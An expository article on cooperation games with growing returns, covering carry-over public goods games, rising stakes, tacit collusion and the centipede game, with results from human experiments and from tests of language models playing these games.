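# Cooperation games with growing returns and the incentives of AI agents

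## What it means for the returns to cooperation to grow

In game theory, a cooperation game is a situation in which each member of a group does better by holding back, although all of them would do better if everyone took part. Joint ventures, shared research, foreign aid and teamwork often have this structure. Textbook versions usually keep the payoffs the same in every round. In a game with growing returns, cooperation now raises what later cooperation can yield. Many real partnerships work this way. Business partners reinvest their profits, neighbours extend an existing irrigation system, and research groups build on their earlier joint results.

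### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The smallest cooperation game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting is dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, because T > R and P > S. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would have got if both had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners under interrogation to explain the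 idea to psychologists.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. *Growth and inequality in public good provision* (Gächter, Mengel and colleagues, 2017) bases its experiment on a version that will serve as a running example. Four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. The marginal per-capita return is the amount a player gets back from each token they put in, here 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

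If players give either everything or nothing, one player's earnings in a single round look like this:

| | The other three contribute | The other three keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute 20 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Keep 20 | 42.5 | 20 |

The four numbers fall in the same order as T, R, P and S. Free-riding (keeping one's own tokens while sharing in what the others contribute) gains a player 12.5 tokens in either column, because a kept token is worth 1 to its owner and a contributed token only 0.375. Yet each player earns 30 tokens if all four contribute and only 20 if all four keep their tokens. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributing raises the group's total, and less than the number of players, so that contributors get back less than they put in.

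Experimenters normally give players a fresh endowment in each round of this game. For example, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study in 134 Honduran villages, used ten identical rounds. In an earlier experiment of this kind by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, which Gächter and colleagues use for comparison, people gave 50 to 60 per cent of their tokens at first and around 10 per cent by round 10.

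### What repetition changes

When a game is repeated, players have future payoffs to lose. How much these payoffs matter to a player depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the player gives to a payoff one round later. One can also read δ as the probability of another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same.

Suppose first that everyone knows the game will last ten rounds. In round 10 there is no future to protect, so every player keeps everything. The players can foresee this in round 9. Nothing they do there will alter round 10, so they keep everything in round 9 too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. This is backward induction. It leaves zero contributions as the only subgame perfect equilibrium, that is, the only set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that actual play never reaches.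 (That last clause matters because it rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.)

The argument is valid, but it requires each player to be sure that the others will reason this way at every stage, even after many rounds in which they visibly did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for some of this in 1982, when they showed that a rational player who merely suspects the other is a reciprocator may cooperate until close to the end.

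Without a known last round, backward induction cannot start, and the folk theorem applies instead. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for infinitely repeated games. If the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium. With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition on the payoffs, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

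James Friedman had earlier found a simpler version, which is enough for the running example. Everyone contributes 20 tokens until somebody doesn't, and then nobody contributes again. A player who defects gains 12.5 tokens once, then loses 10 in every later round by getting 20 instead of 30. At the time of the decision, the later losses are worth 10δ/(1 − δ), which at least equals the gain when δ is 5/9 (about 0.56) or higher. So four players who each see a 60 per cent chance of another round could keep full contribution going.

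The folk theorem gives the range of outcomes that self-interested players can sustain, but not which one they will reach. Universal free-riding is still an equilibrium however patient the players are, and so are many arrangements between that and full cooperation.

A stricter equilibrium concept narrows the range of outcomes. In a Markov equilibrium, behaviour depends only on the present state of the game and not on who did what before. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defends this restriction partly for its simplicity and partly because it respects the idea that bygones are bygones. In the standard public goods game, every round begins in the same state, so players cannot respond to past defection as Friedman's punishment requires, and the only Markov equilibrium is zero contributions. This makes the concept useful for studying games with growth.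 If cooperation appears in a Markov equilibrium, the changing state of the game must be supporting it, since players cannot punish one another for past actions as such.

### The forms that growth can take

A game with a changing state is called a stochastic game. The players' current actions, possibly together with chance, determine the next round's payoffs. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) lists technological innovations, savings, capital stocks and persistent demand shocks as examples of what the state can represent. These are quite different, so it helps to consider what each would do to the four players and their tokens.

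The stakes can rise regardless of what the players do. For example, the players might receive 20 tokens in round 1, 30 in round 2 and 45 in round 3. A market that expands for outside reasons would similarly raise the stakes for the firms in it. This is a borderline case of growing returns because cooperation does not cause the growth, though it can keep the partnership intact until the rounds in which more is at stake.

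With carry-over, players are given tokens only at the start, and they begin each later round with what they held at the end of the previous one. A player who holds N tokens and contributes c of them starts the next round with N − c plus 0.375 times the sum of all four contributions. Here cooperation causes the growth, but the proceeds are private, and each player can withhold them later. The marginal per-capita return stays at 0.375 throughout, so a rich group faces the same conflict in each round as a poor one, with more tokens at stake.

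A shared stock, such as a road or a body of knowledge, persists and benefits everyone in every round. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *The Free Rider Problem*, model such a stock as a durable public good. They distinguish the case where players can take out what they or others put in from the case where the stock shrinks only through depreciation. This distinction does not arise in the standard game, where the pot empties after every round.

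Players may instead improve a technology that they share. In the running example, their efforts might raise the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.6 and beyond. If it passed 4, a contributor would get back more than the contribution and the dilemma would disappear, which carry-over alone can never achieve. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) studies agents who improve a technology while also using it. In its model, the opportunity cost of effort rises along with the returns, because an hour spent improving a tool is an hour not spent using it, and that hour is worth more when the tool is better.

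Finally, returns can rise with the number of contributors. In the standard game, each additional full contributor adds the same 7.5 tokens to everybody's earnings. If the multiplier instead equals the number of people who give their 20 tokens, a lone contributor gets back 5 and would have done better to keep the 20. But when the other three contribute, a player earns 80 by joining them and only 65 by keeping the tokens. Nobody has a dominant choice, and the group has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone contributes or no one does. Voting has a related structure with a threshold, since one more supporter's vote changes the result only when the others are exactly one short. All of this can happen within a single round, and it leads to growth over time only if participation in one round affects how many people take part in later rounds.

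Growing returns differ from large returns because growth changes the weight of tomorrow's payoffs relative to today's. If every token is worth a hundred times as much, the gain from defecting rises a hundredfold, but so does the later loss, and the critical discount factor is still 5/9. Maskin and Tirole build this into their definition of a state. If players have the same options in two games, and the payoffs differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, the games pose the same problem and Markov players must treat them alike.

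The other is accumulation with diminishing benefits. A village that builds a kilometre of road every year is better off every year, but the tenth kilometre may add much less than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an argument by Brennan and Brooks about a single round that also applies here. If each addition to a public good is worth less than the one before, while the cost of contributing stays fixed, the temptation to free-ride increases with what others have already given. So whether a lasting stock brings growing returns depends on how much the next contribution adds.

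### How large the difference becomes

The four players start with 80 tokens in total. If everyone contributes everything, the first round turns the 80 into 120, with or without carry-over. After that, the totals in the two games diverge quickly.

| Round | Group total after the round, fresh endowments | Group total after the round, carry-over | One player's gain from keeping everything in that round, carry-over |
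|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 608 | 63 |
| 10 | 120 | 4,613 | 481 |

The carry-over column is 80 × 1.5^t after t rounds. (Gächter and colleagues report a maximum of about 3,075 tokens for their ten-round game, which is the figure after nine multiplications. Their maximum of about 35,000 for fifteen rounds includes all fifteen.) Players in the standard game keep their earnings from each round, so a fair comparison uses their total over all ten rounds, which is 1,200 tokens. The experimenter supplied 800 of these as endowments, and cooperation created the other 400. In the carry-over game, cooperation created more than 4,500 tokens from a single endowment of 80.

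Lapses in cooperation also lose the group more tokens. If all four players keep their tokens for one round of the standard game, the group forgoes 40 tokens. In the carry-over game, the same lapse reduces the final total by a third, about 1,540 tokens, whether it happens in round 1 or round 10.

Whether a player gains by free-riding depends on the round. Suppose one player keeps all 20 tokens in round 1, and all four contribute everything from round 2 onwards. After round 1 the free-rider has 12.5 tokens more than if they had contributed. But the group now compounds from 110 tokens instead of 120, and the pot is shared equally from then on, so the free-rider finishes with about 1,057 tokens instead of the 1,153 that full contribution would have brought. Early free-riding is therefore a mistake, provided that the others cooperate later anyway. In round 10 nothing remains to compound, and after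 nine rounds of full contribution a player gains 481 tokens by keeping everything. Backward induction starts from this last-round incentive, and Gächter and colleagues prove that zero contributions are still the only subgame perfect equilibrium when the last round is known.

Removing the known end does not by itself restore the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove their version for irreducible games, in which no single player can stop the game from eventually getting from any state to any other. They point out that when changes are irreversible, one deviation can permanently alter what the players can achieve, and the equilibria may be very different from those of a repeated game. The carry-over game is irreversible because keeping leaves the group's total unchanged and giving raises it, so a group that has reached 120 tokens can never return to 80. Their theorem therefore does not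 guarantee cooperation in this game, though cooperation may still be possible.

Growth therefore raises both the value of keeping a partnership going and the gain from betraying it late. For agents that can calculate both, which effect is stronger probably depends on how returns grow, who holds the proceeds and whether anyone can predict when the game will end. Researchers already place AI agents in cooperation games. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), for example, puts language models in the public goods game. But an agent that receives 20 fresh tokens every round never has to choose between 12.5 tokens now and 96 at the end, and it is unclear whether the usual tests of AI agents include that choice.

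## When the stakes rise from round to round

Rising stakes are the easiest form of growth to analyse, because a single number can describe them. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no known end, and every payoff grows at rate g per round. Mutual cooperation gives each player R in the first round, R(1 + g) in the second and R(1 + g)² in the third. Both players follow Friedman's strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting in every later round.

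A player gives next round's payoffs the weight δ, but those payoffs are also 1 + g times as large. Each round therefore counts for q = δ(1 + g) times as much as the one before it, and the two options are worth:

- cooperating for good: R + Rq + Rq² + … = R/(1 − q)
- defecting now: T + Pq + Pq² + … = T + Pq/(1 − q)

Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The standard repeated game has the same condition with δ in place of q, so growth acts like added patience. In the four-player public goods game, the right-hand side is 12.5/22.5, or 5/9. If the endowments grow by half each round, players can keep full contribution going with a discount factor of 0.37, where they would otherwise need 0.56. The comparison is also the same in every round, because the gain from defecting and the later losses grow together. (All this requires q to be below 1. Otherwise the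 sums have no finite value.)

Economists who study cartels use the same condition. In tacit collusion, firms keep their prices high without an explicit agreement because each fears a price war. The sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. A competition-policy report from the French research institute IDEI, *tacit collusion*, analyzes two firms that share a market equally. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves both with no profit. So R is half of T, P is zero, and the firms can collude if δ(1 + g) is at least 1/2.

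The report adds that the European Commission has tended to see growing demand as an obstacle to collusion. The report explains that the formula holds the number of firms fixed, while growing markets attract new ones. If a third firm joins two others, each gets only a third of the profit by colluding, and the threshold for q rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Demand would have to grow by a third every period to make up for the third firm. Growth is therefore more likely to help collusion where something, such as a patent, keeps new firms out.

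### Growth that depends on cooperation

In the calculation so far, the stakes keep rising after a defection. If cooperation causes the growth, a defector loses the growth as well as the partner's goodwill. An invented example shows the difference, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, a discount factor of 0.45 and growth of 10 per cent per round. Here q is 0.495, just short of the threshold of 0.5.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting now |
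|---|---|---|
| Stakes never grow | 5.45 | 5.82 |
| Stakes grow whatever the players do | 5.94 | 5.98 |
| Stakes grow until somebody defects | 5.94 | 5.82 |

Growth that happens whatever the players do makes both options more valuable, because even two players who defect on each other forever get a payoff P that rises every round. The gap between the two options narrows, but defecting is still worth more. If growth instead ends with the first defection, defecting is worth 5 + 0.45/0.55, or about 5.82, the same as in a game without growth, and cooperation becomes the better choice. The lowest discount factor that supports cooperation is 0.50 without growth, about 0.455 with growth that happens regardless, and about 0.437 with growth that depends on cooperation.

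### Booms and recessions

The formula also assumes that growth never stops. If players know when it will stop, growth doesn't help those who are too impatient to cooperate without it. Suppose the four players have a discount factor of 0.45 and know their endowments will grow by half each round until round 20, then stay level. With endless growth, q would be 0.675, well above the 0.56 they need to cooperate. But from round 20 onwards they are in the ordinary repeated game, where their discount factor is too low, so nobody contributes. Players in round 19 then have no later cooperation to protect, so they don't contribute either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

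*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies colluding firms whose demand varies at random. The firms see the current level of demand before they set their prices, and high demand in one period does not make high demand in the next more likely. In a boom, a firm that undercuts its rivals captures an unusually large market, but the price war that follows costs it only average profits. Above a certain level of demand, the gain from undercutting exceeds this loss, so the firms do best to lower their common price until undercutting is no longer profitable.

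In a 1984 working paper, Rotemberg and Saloner used evidence from railways, cars and cement to argue against the usual view at the time that price wars break out in recessions. Cement prices, for example, tended to move against the business cycle even though cement output moved with it.

In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991), demand follows a cycle, so firms can tell whether it will rise or fall. The gain from undercutting is still greatest in a boom. But firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because they have little future profit to lose in a price war. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

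One can see the effect of the time path alone by holding average demand fixed. Two firms with steady demand need a discount factor of 0.5. If demand is either 50 per cent above or 50 per cent below average in each period, with equal chances, the formula in *tacit collusion* gives 0.6. If it strictly alternates between those two levels, the firms need about 0.63, since at every peak they know that the next period will be a bad one. (These models assume that a price war wipes out profits in good times and bad. If recessions also make price wars more painful, falling demand may do less harm to collusion.)

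### Starting small

Partners can also raise the stakes themselves by starting with a small project and enlarging it later. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions, set the stakes jointly, and can betray each other at any time. The paper shows that a strong condition on renegotiation selects a unique equilibrium, in which the partners start small. In a related model, *Starting Small and Commitment*, well-intentioned partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

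When the stakes start small, the victim of an early betrayal loses little. But a partner who plans a betrayal may wait until the stakes are larger, in which case good behaviour at the start doesn't show whether the partner can be trusted.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, tested this trade-off with a prisoner's dilemma that each pair played twice. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0 times the stake. The stakes of the two rounds always added up to 10, so the researchers could vary the growth between rounds without changing the total. Purely selfish players should defect in both rounds, however the stakes are divided.

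Suppose some people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do. A selfish player who meets one can defect in both rounds, or cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. With stakes of 5 in each round, the first plan earns 25 and the second 35. With stakes of 4 and then 6, they earn 22 and 36, and with stakes of 1 and then 9, they earn 13 and 39. Moving the stakes to round 2 therefore gives selfish players more reason to cooperate in round 1, but it also makes that cooperation weaker evidence that a player isn't selfish, and makes defecting in round 2 more profitable.

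In the experiment, pairs earned most when 60 per cent of the stakes were in the second round. In the later games, the best share was an estimated 62 per cent when the players proposed the division and 67 per cent when the computer drew it at random. At these shares, the stakes in the second round are one and a half to two times those in the first. Players who could propose the division moved towards this range with experience. They also earned more than players who got the same division from the computer, which the theory does not predict.

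### When the last round is known

Rising stakes don't get selfish players to cooperate if the players know which round is last and the stakes rise whatever they do. Defecting is dominant in the last round at any scale, so by backward induction they defect in every earlier round too. The gain from defecting is also largest in the last round. In the invented example, where stakes grow by 10 per cent a round, the gain T − R rises from 2 in the first round to 4.7 in the tenth.

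Growth that depends on cooperation can be an exception, because players may value higher stakes even if they expect to defect on each other from then on. But the stakes would have to grow a lot or stay higher for many rounds. Even for a player who doesn't discount the future, the stakes would have to triple to make cooperation worthwhile with one round left. If they grew by 10 per cent, they would have to stay higher for another twenty rounds.

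The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, combines rising stakes with a known end. Two players take turns. The player whose turn it is can take the larger part of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. (The name comes from a version with 100 moves.)

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the best-known experiment. In their four-move version, one pile of 40 cents and another of 10 cents doubled with every pass:

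| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4 the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so should take. The first player foresees this and should take $1.60 at move 3 rather than pass and end up with 80 cents. By the same reasoning the second player should take at move 2 and the first player at move 1, which leaves them with a total of 50 cents instead of the $8 they could have had.

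The dilemma exists only if the pot grows slowly enough for its split. Here, a player who passes and then sees the other take gets 20 per cent of a doubled pot, half of what taking would have brought. *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?* (2026) also uses a doubling pot, starting at 100 coins, but with a 65:35 split. Taking at once brings 65 coins, while passing brings 70 even if the other player takes on the next turn. The only financial reason to take is the fear that the game will end first. (The experimenters did not tell the players when it would.)

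### How people play the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey's players were students at Caltech and Pasadena City College. In each session, every first mover played every second mover exactly once, so nobody could use what they had learned about a particular opponent. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, the first player took the money at once in 7 per cent of the four-move games, 15 per cent of the games with higher payoffs and 1 per cent of the six-move games.

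Most players passed on their first move, then became more likely to take with every turn. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that only one of the 138 students took at every opportunity, while nine passed every time. One player left with $75 after less than an hour, but would have earned $7 by taking at the first move in every game.

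McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results much as Kreps and colleagues explained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If players believe that a few of the others are altruists, even a selfish player does well to pass at first and take later. The model fitted the results, but a follow-up experiment cast doubt on it. In this version the two piles started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller one to the larger. The total never grew, so even an altruist had no reason to pass. Yet over half of the games went beyond the first move. McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey then proposed that people make mistakes, make costly ones less often, and know that others make them too.

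Mistakes can't fully explain the results, because it made a clear difference whether the total grew. When the total was constant, players took much more often after the first move, and all the games ended early. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarizes the wider literature and reports that people mostly stop at the first opportunity when the total is constant, but pass for longer in longer games when it grows.

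Some people pass even though they can reason backwards, so poor reasoning can't be the only explanation for passing. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, had 206 tournament chess players play a six-move centipede game that began with piles of $4 and $1. Only 3.9 per cent of the games ended at the first move, and none of the sixteen grandmasters who moved first stopped there. The same people also played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. The race requires backward reasoning but leaves no room for generosity or trust. Nearly 60 per cent of the chess players found the solution in one variant, and none of those who reasoned perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game.

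These results contradict an earlier study by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, in which 69 per cent of games between chess players ended at the first move and all 26 grandmasters took immediately. Levitt and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, but their race to 100 makes it hard to treat passing as a failure of logic. A player who expects others to pass has a good reason to pass too.

Players tend to take earlier as they gain experience. In McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions, later games ended sooner. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than in the original.

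### How language models play it

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models with 326 people in two six-move centipede games. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, and the player who takes gets 75 per cent of it. If nobody takes, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. In both versions the last player earns most by taking, so backward induction again leads to taking at the first move.

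Behavior varied more between models than between the two versions of the game. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took on most of the moves. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third move on. Most models were far more predictable than people.

GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed the game's comprehension test less than 23 per cent of the time, and the researchers ran all eight models without a reasoning step, so the frequent taking should not be read as backward induction. When the prompt described a person's social preferences, as measured in the human experiment, models took less often if that person was more generous, and their choices came closer to the human ones. Even so, in the version that ends with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every move would have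 resembled the human group more closely than six of the eight models did.

Larger evaluations have concentrated on fixed stakes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Two were centipede games, but the main results on how models behave when they know which round is last come from ten-round cooperation games, such as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and did so 57 per cent of the time in round 10, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

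The larger models played only against fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination, so the percentages are rough. Affonso also cannot tell whether the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake or simply don't apply backward induction. With fixed stakes, an agent that cooperates for nine rounds gains no more by defecting in round 10 than it would have in round 1. If the stakes rose by 10 per cent a round, it would gain about 2.4 times as much by defecting in round 10 as in round 1.

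## When earnings are reinvested in the next round

In the centipede game, one player at a time decides whether to let the pot grow. In the carry-over game that Gächter and colleagues designed, four players decide at once in every round, and the group's wealth grows only when somebody contributes. Each player starts with 20 tokens and gets no more from the experimenter. If player i holds Nᵢ tokens in round t and contributes cᵢ of them, the same player starts round t + 1 with

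Nᵢ(t + 1) = Nᵢ(t) − cᵢ(t) + 0.375 × [c₁(t) + c₂(t) + c₃(t) + c₄(t)].

Adding up the equations for all four players shows that the group's total grows by half of what it contributes. If the group contributes 40 per cent of its tokens, its total grows by 20 per cent, and if it never contributes, its total stays at 80 tokens.

Players earn money only for the tokens they hold after the last round, so they consume nothing along the way. That fits a research partnership that puts all its results into further research. It fits volunteering at a food bank much less well, since volunteers have about the same number of hours each week no matter how the last week went. Gächter and colleagues think many real cases, such as infrastructure and foreign aid, lie in between, because people consume some of the proceeds and reinvest the rest.

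### Why selfish players still contribute nothing

Growth does not by itself upset backward induction. A token contributed in round 1 makes the other three players richer, so they can contribute more later, but this helps the contributor only if they do contribute later.

In the last round, selfish players keep everything, however rich the group has become. In the round before, they know that nobody will contribute in the last round whatever happens now, so they gain nothing from giving their partners more tokens. They therefore keep everything in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

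The carry-over game is not strictly a repeated game, because past choices determine how many tokens a player can contribute. Gächter and colleagues therefore could not simply apply the standard theorems. They still find that the unique subgame perfect equilibrium is for every player to contribute nothing, even if players can pay to punish each other.

*Growth and Inequality in Public Good Games* (Gaechter, Mengel and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, proves the stronger result that, in the game without punishment, even threats nobody would want to carry out cannot get selfish players to contribute. This is because, in the last round in which anyone contributes, a contributor would gain at once by keeping everything from then on. At worst, the others would respond by contributing nothing afterwards, which they were going to do anyway.

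### Contributing for selfish reasons

All of this requires players to be certain that nobody will contribute later. Suppose instead that three players always contribute everything, whatever the fourth does. If the fourth is selfish, how much does that player get back from contributing one token?

With one round left, a selfish player who contributes a token gets back 0.375. With two rounds left, each player first receives 0.375 from the token. In the last round, the selfish player keeps their 0.375 while the other three contribute theirs, a total of 1.125. The selfish player receives 0.375 times that total, or about 0.42, so the token returns about 0.80 in all, still less than the 1 it is worth if kept.

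With three rounds left, the selfish player who contributes a token again gets 0.375 back at once, and the other three players get 1.125 between them. Each token they hold with two rounds to go is worth 0.80 to the selfish player, so the total return is 0.375 + 1.125 × 0.80, or 1.27, and the selfish player now gains by contributing. The return rises by half with each additional round remaining.

In a ten-round game the selfish player should therefore contribute everything in the first eight rounds and nothing in the last two:

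| Rounds in which the selfish player contributes everything | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 425 |
| First seven | 1,645 |
| First eight | 1,738 |
| First nine | 1,634 |
| All ten | 1,153 |

With fresh endowments, a selfish player would have no reason to contribute, even with the same generous partners. The partners start every round with 20 tokens regardless of earlier contributions, so a contributed token returns only 0.375 tokens to the contributor in every round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) also note in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games* that carry-over changes this, making early contributions a best response even to people who contribute unconditionally. The selfish player contributes early to make these partners wealthier and exploits that wealth later.

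### How much doubt is enough

Unconditional contributors are an extreme case. Gächter and colleagues also consider a group of selfish players who each think the other three might be conditional cooperators. A selfish player may then contribute to keep the others cooperating, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

The necessary chance can be found by comparing two plans in a ten-round game where the other players are about to contribute everything in round 1. If the player keeps everything, they have one very good round, after which nobody contributes. If the player contributes, the result depends on the others. If the others are conditional cooperators, everyone can go on contributing to the end. If they are selfish and stop in round 2, the player contributes alone once before noticing.

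| | Fresh endowments | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything from round 1 | 222.5 | 42.5 |
| Contribute, and the others carry on to the end | 300 | 1,153 |
| Contribute, and the others stop in round 2 | 197.5 | 11.25 |
| Chance of conditional cooperators needed | 24% | 2.7% |

The gamble risks about as much in both games. The player loses 25 tokens with fresh endowments and about 31 with carry-over if the others stop. But the prize is 77.5 tokens in one game and over 1,100 in the other, so a much smaller chance of winning it is enough. (A selfish player would also keep everything in the last round, which makes contributing early a little more attractive than the table suggests.)

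For a game of T rounds, Gächter and colleagues give the threshold as 50/(20T + 5) with fresh endowments and 6.25/(4 × 1.5^T − 2.25) with carry-over. If the chance that the other three are conditional cooperators exceeds the threshold, players contribute for at least part of the game in every sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium is a version of subgame perfect equilibrium for games in which players are unsure about each other. *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality* (Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general form of the carry-over threshold from the comparison in the table.

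Gächter and colleagues report a threshold of 0.19 for the standard game with ten rounds, but the formula printed just above that figure gives 50/205, or 0.24. The comparison in the table matches the formula exactly, so 0.24 is probably the figure to use. The gap between the two games is large either way, and it widens as the game gets longer. With fifteen rounds, the thresholds are 16 per cent in the standard game and 0.4 per cent when earnings are reinvested.

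These figures are the chances that all three partners are conditional cooperators, so they understate how much a player must doubt that each partner is selfish. If the player judged each partner separately, a joint chance of 2.7 per cent would mean a 30 per cent chance for each one. In the standard game, the chance for each would have to be about 62 per cent. Growth still makes cooperation much easier to justify, but the player needs more than a slight doubt that the partners are selfish.

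### What people did

Gächter and colleagues ran their experiment at Maastricht University with 656 participants. Of the 38 groups that played the basic game without punishment, 23 played ten rounds and 15 played fifteen. Everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had held and contributed. At the end, they received 5 cents for each token.

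Players contributed about 55 per cent of their tokens in round 1. The share fell until round 8 and then stayed at about 35 per cent in the ten-round games, well above the roughly 10 per cent at the end of Fehr and Gächter's standard game. In the fifteen-round games, the share began to fall again after round 10 and ended between 10 and 20 per cent, so growth may have delayed the usual decline without preventing it.

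The small-doubt argument explains only part of this. In the last round of a ten-round game, nobody has future cooperation to protect, yet people still contributed about a third of what they had. Some of them must have had other reasons to contribute, or misunderstood the incentives.

Groups ended up with very different amounts:

| Group's tokens at the end | Mean | Median | Poorest group | Richest group |
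|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, no punishment | 440 | 299 | 158 | 1,663 |
| 10 rounds, punishment | 540 | 143 | 0 | 2,724 |
| 15 rounds, no punishment | 1,503 | 422 | 155 | 8,687 |
| 15 rounds, punishment | 713 | 248 | 0 | 5,096 |

Without punishment, even the poorest groups nearly doubled their 80 tokens, but few came close to what they could have had. On average, the ten-round groups reached less than 10 per cent of the 4,613 tokens that full contributions would have brought. (Gächter and colleagues give 14 per cent because they use the maximum after nine rounds of growth.)

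Compounding makes groups differ more in wealth than in behaviour. A group that contributes 30 per cent of its tokens in every round ends ten rounds with about 324 tokens, and a group that contributes 60 per cent ends with about 1,103. The second group contributes at twice the rate but ends up more than three times as rich, and after fifteen rounds it would be more than six times as rich. This is also why the means in the table are so far above the medians, and why a comparison of mean wealth depends heavily on a few groups.

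Gächter and colleagues looked for signs that the richer groups contained nicer people. At the end of the experiment, they invited participants to donate some of their earnings to Doctors without Borders. People from the richer groups gave no more than people from the poorer ones, although they had earned about three times as many tokens. None of the 14 personality questions explained a group's wealth either. Wealth in round 2 was a better predictor of wealth in round 10, with a correlation of 0.48.

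### Taking away growth or inequality

Unlike in the standard game, groups in the carry-over game can grow richer, and their members can become unequal because someone who free-rides in one round has more tokens in the next. Gächter and colleagues tried to separate growth from inequality with additional versions of the game.

To remove growth, the researchers rescaled everyone's tokens after each round so that the group always had 80. Contributions fell close to zero, but the rescaling had also removed most of the reason to cooperate. As the researchers point out, if the total always returns to 80, contributing in the first nine rounds can't make the group richer and only transfers part of a fixed total from the contributor to the others. The result is therefore not strong evidence that growth drives cooperation, and we can infer little from it about how people would behave in a game where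 cooperation is useful but doesn't compound.

To remove inequality, the experimenters pooled the group's tokens after each round and gave everyone an equal share. Contributions rose by an average of 26 tokens without punishment and 42 with it. Here too, the change affected incentives as well as inequality, because a kept token was worth only 0.25 tokens to its owner in the next round, while a contributed one was worth 0.375. To keep some temptation to free-ride, the experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen round instead of the last, but they calculated that selfish players still had a reason to contribute in the first five rounds. Gächter and colleagues call the results suggestive, which seems right.

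### Why punishment destroys wealth

In many public goods experiments, players see who contributed and can then punish each other, usually by paying one token for every three they remove from another player. This often works well in a standard game. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions were around 600 per cent higher with punishment, and from round 4 onwards groups also earned more, even after subtracting the tokens they had destroyed.

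Punishment had a similar effect on the share of tokens that groups contributed in the carry-over game. Groups that could punish contributed about 60 per cent of their tokens throughout, while the share in other groups fell to 35 per cent. But the groups that could punish had fewer tokens to contribute. In the ten-round games, the median group with punishment ended with less than half as much as the median group without it, and some groups destroyed everything they had.

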